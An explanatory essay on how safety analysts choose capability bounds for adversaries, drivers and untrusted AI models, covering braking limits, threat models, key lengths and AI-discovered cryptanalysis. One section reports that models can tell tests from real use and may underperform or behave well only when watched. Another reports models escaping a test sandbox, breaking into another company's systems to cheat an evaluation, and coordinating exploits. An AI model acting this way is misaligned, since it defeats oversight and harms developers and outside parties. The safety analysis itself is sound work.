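# How safety analysts decide what capabilities to assume of adversaries, users and untrusted AI models

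## What a capability bound is and why every threat model needs one

A capability bound is the most that a safety analyst assumes another actor can do. Road engineers, nuclear regulators, computer security analysts and AI developers all set such bounds, and their proofs and test results hold only while the other actors stay within them.

Take a car following another car along a single lane. The one behind needs a gap large enough that a sudden stop ahead won't cause a crash, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived that gap for automated vehicles at the company Mobileye. In their worst case the lead car, travelling at speed $v_f$, brakes at the highest rate the model allows, $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. The following car, at speed $v_r$, needs a response time $\rho$ to react and may still be speeding up in the meantime,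 by at most $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. By then its speed is at most $u = v_r + \rho\,a_{\max,\text{accel}}$, and from there it brakes by at least $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ until it stops. The smallest safe gap is the distance the rear car covers in all this, less the distance the front car covers:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ \rho\,\frac{v_r + u}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u^2}{a_{\min,\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{a_{\max,\text{brake}}}\right)\right\}$$

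(Taking the larger of the two values keeps the gap from coming out negative.)

The designer of the following car knows that car's brakes and reaction time, and its sensors can measure the speed of the car ahead. But someone else controls how hard the car ahead brakes, so the designer has to assume a value for $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. As an illustration, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the following car has a response time of one second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and can brake at 6 m/s². If the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the required gap is 60 metres, and if the limit is 10 m/s², it is 71 metres. With no limit, the last term vanishes, the gap grows to 116 metres, and the following car must treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under that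 requirement.

Other cars can also swerve, and on a highway with cars on all sides, no action protects a driver from every swerve the neighbours could physically make. A driver who insisted on that protection could not drive at all. The model therefore needs a finite limit on the behaviour assumed of other cars. The proof of safety holds only within that limit, so if the lead car brakes harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, the cars may collide.

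### Threat models, bounds and exceedance rates

A threat model describes who might cause harm, and with what aims, knowledge, resources and access. The capability bound is the part that limits what those people or systems are assumed to be able to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the version common in machine learning research on defending image classifiers and similar systems against inputs designed to make them err. Its threat models list the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The capability bound is often a single number, $\epsilon$, which is the maximum distance allowed between the altered picture and the original on some chosen measure.

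A threat model needs a bound because an attacker without limits could tamper with an image classifier's stored weights or plant a backdoor in the model instead of altering the picture, and no defence of the kind being tested would help. A claim of security against every attacker is therefore false from the start. If a claim names no attacker, its author can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a proposed defence is either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives unconstrained attacks a smaller role as sanity checks. Test results also depend on the bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, because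 a backdoor that steers a robot to an attacker's chosen action poses a different risk from a printed patch that degrades the robot's performance.

Few bounds are guaranteed to hold. The exceedance rate is how often analysts expect an actor to go beyond the bound, per hour, per year or per attempt. Flood planning offers a clear example, with a river in place of the actor. In the 1960s the US government based its flood insurance programme on the flood level that a river has a 1 per cent chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a US Geological Survey guide, describes that level as a balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26 per cent. The 1 per cent estimate goes out of date because paving, new reservoirs and shifts in climate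 change how often the river reaches a given height.

A bound is hard to judge without knowing how often it is exceeded. A limit of 10 m/s² on the lead car's braking is a much safer assumption if drivers exceed it once in a million hours than if they exceed it every week.

### What capability consists of

One number is enough to describe the lead car's capability. Most other actors have several kinds of capability: skill, knowledge of the defence, money, time, numbers, equipment and access. The most explicit attempt to add these up is in the evaluation manual of Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. An evaluator who finds a possible attack on a product uses five factors to score what an attacker would need to carry it out.

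| Factor | Lowest level | Highest level | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | a day or less | more than six months | 0–19 |
| Expertise | layman | experts in several distinct fields | 0–8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public information | secrets known to a few individuals | 0–11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access | access for a month or more, or to 100 or more samples | 0–10 |
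| Equipment | standard | several kinds of custom-made equipment | 0–9 |

The total is the "attack potential" the attack requires. Totals below 10 count as Basic, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as beyond High. A certificate is therefore a capability bound measured in points. If a product's maker claims resistance to attackers of High potential and an evaluator breaks in with an attack that totals 21 points, the product fails.

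Adding points makes sense only if one kind of capability can substitute for another, and Common Criteria states explicitly that it can. Other things being equal, an expert who needs a week (6 + 1) scores the same as a proficient person who needs a month (3 + 4). The point values are a convention for making judgements consistent. The manual says that nobody has proved them mathematically and that evaluators may have to adjust them for particular technologies.

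The table has no row for two items on the longer list, money and the number of attackers. Money is presumably missing because it works by buying the others. Several proficient people still score as "proficient", which may be reasonable for a smart card but would be absurd for a guarded building, where how many attackers there are is among the first things a planner wants to know.

Defenders are tempted to count on secrecy, so a threat model should treat the attacker's knowledge of the defence separately. The usual rule in security, Kerckhoffs' principle, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender some secrets, such as encryption keys, provided that the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. Attackers also differ in the kind of access they have, as well as the amount. Someone who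 can change a model's training data can plant a backdoor before anybody uses the model, which someone who can only use the finished system can't do.

Substitution also makes bounds outdated. Common Criteria notes that freely distributed attack tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks beyond their own skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies the same idea to AI. A state, a laboratory or a novice each starts with some of what they need, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access, and an AI model can supply some of the rest. It can explain uranium enrichment but can't provide a centrifuge. A bound of "attackers without expert knowledge" may therefore cover more capable attackers with each new model, while a bound based on scarce materials may change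 little.

Motivation belongs with the attacker's aims but is hard to separate from capability, because a strongly motivated attacker will acquire skill and equipment, while a capable but unmotivated one may never use them. Common Criteria treats motivation as a guide to the resources an attacker will commit, and describes a probability of attack as difficult to derive from it except at the extremes.

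### Users, adversaries and untrusted models

How far an analyst can trust a record of past behaviour depends on why the actor behaves that way.

Ordinary users don't deliberately push to the limit of what they can do. A driver brakes hard because a child has run into the road, regardless of how close the car behind is. Circumstances produce these extreme actions, so a large enough record of driving gives some idea of how often they will recur. Human drivers already reason like this. An overview of an automated-driving standard by IEEE (2022), the engineering body, starts from the observation that people follow other cars based on experience, without preparing for the theoretical worst case.

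Adversaries choose their actions to exploit the limit. Carlini and colleagues give an example that shows how much this changes. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and will probably report a system that never fails. An attacker has no reason to pick inputs at random, and may search for the bad one and then use it every time. This is why security researchers insist on testing against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. It is also why an exceedance rate taken from past attacks is shakier than one taken from floods. Rivers do not study the levee. (The line between users and adversaries runs through motives, so a driver who brakes hard to stage a crash for the insurance money is an adversary, in an ordinary car.)

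An AI model is untrusted when analysts assume in a safety argument that it may be working against its developer, whether or not anyone has evidence that it is. Unlike a bank planning for burglars, the developer can test the model at any time. But a test measures only what the model does during the test, and the model may notice that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) finds that leading models can often distinguish an evaluation from real use. A model that does so might deliberately underperform, which would make its measured capability too low, or behave well only while it is under observation. Measured capability could also be too high, as the paper notes, if a model scores highly by exploiting its knowledge that the task is a test.

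It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on reasoning models' later behaviour, and work by Nayan and colleagues that distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. Noticing a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is gaming it, but it is enough that analysts should not treat the model's score as the limit of its capability without further argument.

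### Too low and too high

A capability bound set too low leaves a real danger uncovered. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. According to the company's preliminary account, summarised by CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The isolation relied on the false assumption that the models could not break out, despite earlier warnings. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before; OpenAI patched the holes and resumed training, and agents rebuilt the channel within days.

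A bound set too high wastes effort or rules out useful systems. Designers of anonymity networks, which hide who is talking to whom, have traditionally planned for an adversary who can watch all traffic. Gallagher, Barradas and Santos (2023) argue that designers who consider only such adversaries may miss informed trade-offs between security and usefulness. Hiding from such an adversary tends to require delays or dummy traffic, which users don't need if they are worried only about an employer or a local internet provider. *Mickens on Security* (Schneier on Security, 2015) quotes the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that real threat models come down to "Mossad or not-Mossad", and that against not-Mossad a good password and some care with email will probably do.

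Setting a capability bound too low gets more attention than setting it too high, because it eventually leads to an incident with a specific date and victim. The harm from a bound that is too high is spread across slow services and products that nobody built, which are seldom investigated.

### What is possible, what is likely and what is fair to require

People who argue over where a bound should lie are often answering different questions: what the actor could possibly do, what the actor is likely to do, or what the defender can fairly be required to withstand.

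Physics and engineering determine how hard the car ahead could brake, and records show how hard drivers usually brake. Neither determines how much braking the following car must be ready for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set that value, since it determines what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. They draw on the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others but need not guard against every conceivable act. IEEE gives the example of German rules that let designers assume vehicles ahead slow by at most 10 m/s². The IEEE standard uses the term "reasonably foreseeable" for behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

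Analysts go wrong when they treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. They can't estimate how often an attack will happen from the fact that it is possible, and the absence of past attacks is weak evidence about an adversary who has not yet tried. A harder mistake to notice is confusing what is fair to expect of a defender with how likely an attack is. For example, the Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that US nuclear plants must withstand the largest threat that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to meet, and GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) makes clear that larger attacks are possible. Excusing the guards from defending against those attacks may be fair, but it doesn't make the attacks less likely, so somebody else has to cover the remaining risk or knowingly accept it.

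To decide on a capability bound, analysts draw on worst-case theory, recorded traffic, intelligence on past attacks, incident records, controlled experiments, capability tests and expert judgement. These sources usually leave a range of defensible bounds, and someone has to choose one.

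## Worst-case theory: attackers limited only by computing power or stated rules

Cryptographers have the oldest systematic way of setting a capability bound. They assume the attacker has every advantage they can think of except one or two, then try to show that the system is still secure. This method doesn't require records of past attacks or a guess about who the attacker might be.

Analysts usually start by assuming that the attacker knows how the system works, following Kerckhoffs' principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist writing about French military ciphers, argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. This is practical because an army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys the same day, but might need years to replace every machine. Analysts still assume that the attacker lacks the key and has limited computing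 power to search for it.

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao assumed an attacker who controls the network. The attacker in the Dolev–Yao model can't break the ciphers but is otherwise unrestricted, and so can read, block, alter and replay every message and also take part as an ordinary user.

Such an attacker can still do a lot of damage, as one of their examples shows. Alice encrypts a secret with Bob's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but only Bob can reverse, and sends it with her name attached. To confirm receipt, Bob's computer encrypts the same secret for the sender named in the message and sends it back. An attacker, Mallory, intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with "Mallory" and passes it on. Bob's computer then encrypts the secret for Mallory, who can read it without breaking the cipher.

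The Dolev–Yao model limits the attacker to a list of permitted moves, so analysts can have a computer search for harmful combinations and, for some protocols, prove that none exists. But this limit isn't numerical, and it comes with no estimate of how often real attackers would exceed it. The model also assumes unbreakable ciphers, so someone else has to work out how close the real ones come. It leaves out an attacker who has already broken into a user's computer or who talks the user into giving up the secret.

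### Turning a computing budget into a key length

A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values. If an attacker can do no better than try them all, the strength of a cipher comes down to arithmetic. Suppose the attacker can test $10^{18}$ keys a second, which is generous, since the first supercomputers to reach that speed were counting single arithmetic operations and testing a key takes many. The time needed to try every key is then

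$$\frac{2^{80}}{10^{18}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{weeks}, \qquad \frac{2^{128}}{10^{18}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20}\ \text{seconds} \approx 10^{13}\ \text{years}.$$

The same calculation gives an exceedance rate of about one in $10^{13}$, which is the chance that an attacker who ran this machine for a year would find a given 128-bit key.

If attackers' computing power doubles every 18 months, each doubling lets them search keys one bit longer in the same time, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Attackers would therefore need $48 \times 1.5 = 72$ years to offset the 48 extra bits in a 128-bit key, after which a search of all $2^{128}$ keys would also take two weeks.

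Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this reasoning into a general method built on explicitly stated parameters. They needed a starting point, and chose DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977, which has a 56-bit key. By default they assume that DES gave adequate commercial protection until 1982. They then add one bit for every 18-month doubling in the computing power that a given sum buys, and another for every ten years, in which they expect attackers' budgets to double. The key length for an ordinary cipher in year $y$ is

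$$d(y) = 56 + \frac{y - 1982}{1.5} + \frac{y - 1982}{10}.$$

For 2026 this comes to 90 bits. Including the growth in budgets also shortens the 72 years in the example to about 63.

The formula does not describe a particular attacker. It depends on the judgement that 56 bits was enough in 1982, and a reader who thinks DES was already weak by then can put in an earlier year and get a longer key. That judgement and the growth rates are at least visible, so people who disagree can see which number they disagree about.

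Government agencies disagree about the minimum key length for ordinary ciphers in the 2020s. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists 112 bits for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 128 for the French and German security agencies, and 256 for the US National Security Agency (NSA). Going from 112 to 256 bits multiplies the attacker's work by $2^{144}$ but hardly increases the defender's. AES, the cipher that replaced DES, uses 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key. Few other defenders can gain so much safety for so little extra work, which makes the exact choice of bound less important.

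A long key protects only against attackers who attack the key itself. Mallory would have gotten the secret from Bob's computer at any key length. Lenstra and Verheul warn in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications* that protection depends in particular on how engineers build the cipher into a working system, but they don't address that problem.

### Better algorithms

The 72-year figure also depends on the attacker trying keys one by one. Public-key systems such as RSA have mathematical structure that a clever method can exploit to skip most of the search. Lenstra and Verheul allowed for this by assuming that better methods would make attacks on RSA twice as effective every 18 months, on top of the growth in hardware. They assumed no such progress for ordinary ciphers.

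Discoveries can arrive all at once rather than at the steady rate that is convenient for planning. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) credits the attack to researchers using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. The table shows the estimated work needed to break each version of HAWK before and after the attack, with the reduction converted into years of hardware growth at one bit per 18 months.

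| Version | Work before | Work after | Bits lost | Equivalent hardware growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ | 26 | 39 years |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ | 42 | 63 years |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ | 106 | 159 years |

In under three days, the model found an advantage over HAWK-512 that an attacker relying on faster computers would have had to wait 63 years to get. The two larger versions are still impractical to attack, and the result affects no system in use. But HAWK may no longer be a viable candidate. CyberScoop reports that its keys would have to double in size to restore the lost security, which Anthropic thinks would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

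On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published its next results, four papers on lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had produced. A lattice is a regular grid of points. In hundreds of dimensions, some simple-sounding questions about it, such as which grid point is nearest to a given position, become extremely hard. Two widely used NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on such problems to resist future quantum computers. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore that regularity, on the assumption that structured lattices are as hard to break as generic ones.

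One of the four papers shows that a quantum computer could exploit the structure. Two numbers describe the lattices in question: the degree $n$, which is the size of each structured component, and the rank $k$, which is the number of components. Leaving out less important factors, the new algorithm takes time

$$n^{\,\text{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $\text{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. With $k$ fixed, this kind of growth is called quasi-polynomial, and it is far slower than exponential growth. To see how much slower, take the simplest case, $n^{\log_2 n}$. Doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises the cost from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$, whereas a cost of $2^n$ would go from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$.

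These figures show only how the required computation grows. At the sizes in use, the attack is infeasible. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic gave the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with this attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, on assumptions that favour the attacker. (The observable universe contains roughly $2^{266}$ atoms.) Older attacks need far less computation and are already infeasible.

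ML-KEM and ML-DSA also scale in the way that helps the attacker least. They reach higher security levels by raising the rank $k$ while keeping $n$ at 256, but the algorithm's advantage appears as $n$ increases. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that the computation required is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the practical effect may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

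| Target | What the November 2026 papers changed |
|---|---|
| Structured-lattice problems as $n$ grows | Quantum attacks scale far better than cryptographers had believed |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA at the sizes in use | Unbroken; the new attack costs more than older ones |
| Mainstream lattice systems attacked with conventional computers | No improvement found |
| Unstructured lattices attacked with quantum computers | No improvement found; other results in the set strengthen the theory behind them |

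NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Anthropic has less "long-term confidence" in the two standards than before, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. Both positions can be reasonable. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once someone finds a method, so a key has to withstand the algorithms of 2050 as well as 2026. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

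A separate set of discoveries may matter more, but the public knows little about them. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the internet, are broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, based on which systems the NSA told organisations to look for. If this expert's reading is right, the affected systems are ones that cryptographers had rated at about 128 bits, a level that was supposed to hold for $10^{13}$ years. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, raises the possibility that the NSA already knew. Designers choose key lengths based on the best attack they know of, and an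 intelligence agency with a better one has good reason to keep it secret.

Cryptographers cannot calculate how many bits of security a scheme has against an unknown algorithm, so they hedge. CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. Combining schemes is already common. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm. But hedging also has risks. Ryan advised organisations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change was more likely to expose their data than the new attack was.

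CIRG also asks AI companies to publish their failed attempts, including what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. This would help a good deal, because the absence of a known attack is much stronger evidence of security when a capable model has spent a month looking for one than when nobody has tried.

### Attack rules in machine learning

In the 2010s, machine learning researchers adopted the worst-case approach to test image classifiers. They usually assumed that an attacker could change a picture by a total of at most $\epsilon$. This limit is precise and allows fair comparisons between defences, but it is hard to say which real attackers it describes.

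Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on such defences studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and gains little from a change too small for people to see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic case in which the attacker needed changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling one. They proposed starting with what the attacker wants and asking which inputs would achieve it. A spammer, for example, can write any message that still advertises the product, and doesn't have to keep it close to an original.

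A year later, Carlini and colleagues also asked researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capability, but were more accepting of unrealistic rules. They said researchers may want to know how a classifier behaves in the worst case, or how far it falls short of human vision, whether or not anyone would attack it that way. This seems right, as long as nobody treats the resulting score as a measure of security, because a classifier that withstands every change smaller than $\epsilon$ can still fail when somebody puts a sticker on a road sign.

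The rule has another gap, even for researchers who accept it. It limits which pictures an attacker may submit, but not how cleverly the attacker chooses among them. A defence that survives a test has withstood only the tester's search method, and an adaptive attacker may have a better one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly, while keeping to the rules that each defence's designers had set.

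Better algorithms had broken these defences, much as they later weakened HAWK. But cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after outsiders have spent years failing to break it, whereas many of these defences had been tested little except by their own designers. Researchers have been slow to learn this lesson. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, found that most of the language-model defences it examined had looked strong against weak attackers but failed against adaptive ones.

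Researchers can close this gap with a proof. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter built image classifiers with a guarantee that no change below a given size will alter the answer, however clever the attacker is. The guarantee carries a small chance of statistical error. It also covers only small changes to a picture, so Gilmer's objection still applies.

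### Skill, stealth and persuasion

Key length works as a measure because guessing a key consists of identical steps. An analyst can count the steps, estimate the resources each one takes, and double their number by adding one bit to the key. Most of the capabilities that worry safety analysts don't divide into identical steps like this.

Skill has no natural unit. Someone looking for a flaw in a program has no fixed list of possibilities to check. The program may have hundreds of flaws or none, and an expert may quickly find one that a novice would never find. The points in Common Criteria, the certification scheme for computer products, put attackers in a rough order, but they don't measure how much harder one product is to break than another. Cryptographers have the same problem. Finding the attack on HAWK took skill, and no formula for key length predicted it.

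The same intruder may be invisible to one monitoring system and obvious to another, so a measurement of stealth applies only to a particular attacker and monitor, and goes out of date when either changes. The most successful intrusions are also missing from the data, because nobody noticed them.

Worst-case theory is hard to apply to persuasion because people vary a great deal in how easily they are persuaded. If a fraudulent phone call fools one employee in a hundred, a caller who tries 100 employees has a 63 per cent chance of fooling at least one, assuming that each call is independent of the rest. If training halves the rate at which employees are fooled, the caller needs about twice as many calls to have the same chance. Adding a single bit to a cipher's key gives the same protection, since it doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A cipher's designer can add another 48 bits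 with little extra computation, but nobody knows how to make employees harder to fool by a comparable factor.

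## Recorded traffic and the limits assumed of other drivers

Braking, unlike persuasion, can be measured in standard units, and drivers brake in public many times an hour. Engineers can record thousands of examples and count how often the car ahead slows harder than a given rate. Few other safety analysts have such good evidence about the actors they plan for. Yet regulators and researchers still differ by a factor of two or three on how hard they assume the car ahead can brake, and part of the disagreement is about choices that more recordings can't settle.

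### What designers have to assume

In April 2022 IEEE published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that lists the assumptions designers of automated vehicles must make about other road users. It covers only "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which must be technically possible and occur at a credible or measurable rate. The first condition excludes a lorry that stops instantly from 90 km/h, and the second excludes things that drivers could physically do but that nobody has good reason to expect. Because the rate may be "credible" instead of measured, designers can include behaviour missing from their recordings.

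The standard starts from common driving situations. A January 2022 IEEE overview lists seven and gives examples of what the designer has to limit in each.

| Situation | What the designer has to limit |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | how hard the one ahead brakes |
| Driving alongside another road user | sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Driving with one road user ahead and one behind | for the one behind: strongest acceleration, weakest braking, slowest response |
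| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | speed, how quickly they turn, response time |
| Crossing the path of oncoming traffic, as in overtaking | strongest acceleration, weakest braking, drift within the lane |
| A junction with other road users in view | strongest and weakest braking, how quickly they turn, response time |
| A junction with other road users hidden | strongest braking, acceleration forwards and sideways, how quickly they turn |

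Most of these limits set a maximum on what another road user will do. The driver behind is a danger when they do too little, so the designer assumes that this driver will brake at no less than a minimum rate and react within a set time.

The standard leaves most of the numbers to the designer. A companion review of 30 technical documents shows why it would be hard to agree on one number. The top speeds it lists for pedestrians include 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory, 4.0 m/s for people jogging, and 12.4 m/s for a pedestrian running across a junction. The last is roughly Usain Bolt's top speed, and a car that allowed for it at every kerb would have to drive very slowly through town.

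Two later documents build on the standard. IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025), gives guidance on choosing values, checking them and revising them as an encounter unfolds. For instance, a designer could assume harder braking from a lead car that has already braked sharply twice. IEEE has also approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, with almost the same scope as the original. IEEE states that neither the standard nor its amendment guarantees the safety of the whole system, and both leave out errors in what the automated car perceives or predicts, such as failing to see a pedestrian.

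The simplest way to set limits on what other road users are assumed to do is to use the largest recorded values. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, did this with almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The greatest sideways speed of vehicles passing alongside a car was 0.31 m/s. For cyclists it was 0.0 m/s because the 73 recorded cases happened to include no sideways speed, so a designer who took that figure literally would assume that cyclists never swerve.

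The largest value in a small sample is a weak bound on later values. If encounters are independent and alike, the next one after $n$ has up to a 1 in $n+1$ chance of exceeding the largest so far. That chance is up to 1 in 74 after the 73 cyclist cases and up to 1 in 2,833 after the 2,832 cases with vehicles. Even at the lower rate, a fleet of cars could exceed the recorded maximum often, because it would pass 2,832 vehicles in a morning.

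### Fixed limits and what they cost

Regulators have settled very few of these numbers, and in January 2022 IEEE knew of only two. One is Germany's limit of 10 m/s² on how hard a vehicle ahead is assumed to brake. The other comes from the United Nations rule on automated lane keeping, which at that time treated any braking demand above 5.0 m/s² by the automated system as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE presents both as statements of what is reasonably foreseeable, but the UN figure describes the automated car's own braking and only implies that ordinary traffic shouldn't force it to brake that hard.

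A deceleration of 10 m/s² is close to the physical limit, since a car can't brake harder than its tyres grip. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) puts the sliding friction coefficient of dry roads between 0.5 and 1.0, which allows about 5 to 10 m/s². The German rule is therefore nearly a worst-case assumption, and drivers will hardly ever brake harder.

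The price is road space. In the earlier car-following example, with both cars at 30 m/s, the formula from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (who call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety) gives a safe gap in metres of

$$d \approx 116 - \frac{450}{B},$$

where $B$ is the hardest braking assumed of the lead car, in m/s².

The required gap is 71 metres at the German limit and 34 metres at 5.47 m/s², a limit that Dutch researchers derived from recorded traffic. The proof behind the formula requires $B$ to be larger than the following car's own braking rate, here 6 m/s², but the 34-metre result still holds because the following car remains the faster of the two until the lead car has stopped. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap, a lane carries about 1,400 cars an hour under the German limit and about 2,800 under the Dutch one.

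### A limit from 63 hours of driving

The Dutch figure comes from *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2022). To quantify "reasonably foreseeable", they first chose how often behaviour could fall outside the foreseeable range. They then used 63 hours of recordings to estimate a range for the vehicle ahead, such that a driver has only a 1 per cent chance of encountering behaviour outside it in an hour on the road. The range extends to a starting speed of 50 m/s, a loss of speed of 35 m/s and a deceleration of 5.47 m/s².

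A longer version, which de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) published under the same title, explains the steps. Twenty experienced drivers took a car fitted with radars and a camera round the same 50-kilometre route six times each. The researchers searched the recordings for every occasion when the vehicle ahead slowed down and found 1,300, or 20.6 an hour. To leave only 0.01 events an hour outside the range, the range has to contain a share $P$ of all events such that

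$$20.6 \times (1 - P) = 0.01,$$

which makes $P$ 99.95 per cent. So they needed to know how hard the hardest 1 event in about 2,000 would be, and they had 1,300 events.

The researchers tried two ways of estimating beyond their data. One, kernel density estimation, replaces each recorded event with a small bell-shaped curve and adds the curves together, producing a smooth distribution that continues past the most extreme event. It gave 5.47 m/s² in the first paper and 5.41 m/s² in the longer one. Beyond the last data point, however, the estimate depends on the shape of the bell, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose that shape only for a practical reason.

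The second method comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate rare floods. It discards the ordinary events and fits a curve to the largest, because under mild conditions the tails of very different distributions approach one family of shapes. De Gelder and Op den Camp kept the hardest tenth of their events, about 130, all with a deceleration above 1.18 m/s². The number of events per hour in which the vehicle ahead brakes harder than $x$ is then

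$$r(x) = 20.6 \times 0.1 \times \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x - 1.18}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

with a fitted shape $\gamma$ of 0.051 and a fitted scale $\beta$ of 0.36 m/s². The table compares the two methods' limits in m/s².

| How often the vehicle ahead may exceed the limit | Kernel density estimate | Extreme value fit |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 | 2.34 |
| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 | 3.36 |

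The same recordings and the same accepted rate therefore support a limit of either 5.41 or 3.36. In the car-following example, the lower figure would shrink the gap from 33 metres to about 8, which a car at that speed covers in a quarter of a second. (The formula doesn't apply at 3.36, so the 8 metres comes from tracking the motion of both cars directly.)

Estimates for rarer events are less certain. Extending the fitted curve to 10 m/s² gives one such event in about 4 million hours. If $\gamma$ were 0 instead of 0.051, the estimate would be one in about 20 billion hours. The standard error of $\gamma$ is about 0.09, so 130 events are too few to distinguish between the two estimates.

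A further complication with either number is that the researchers measured the average deceleration over each event, whereas IEEE's limits and the safe-gap formula apply at every moment. They also assumed that the lead vehicle's speed falls along a sinusoidal curve, on which the peak deceleration is $\pi/2$ times the average. An average of 5.47 m/s² then means a peak of 8.6 m/s². The 34-metre gap is enough if the lead car follows the curve to a standstill, but if its driver holds the peak deceleration, the car behind needs 64 metres.

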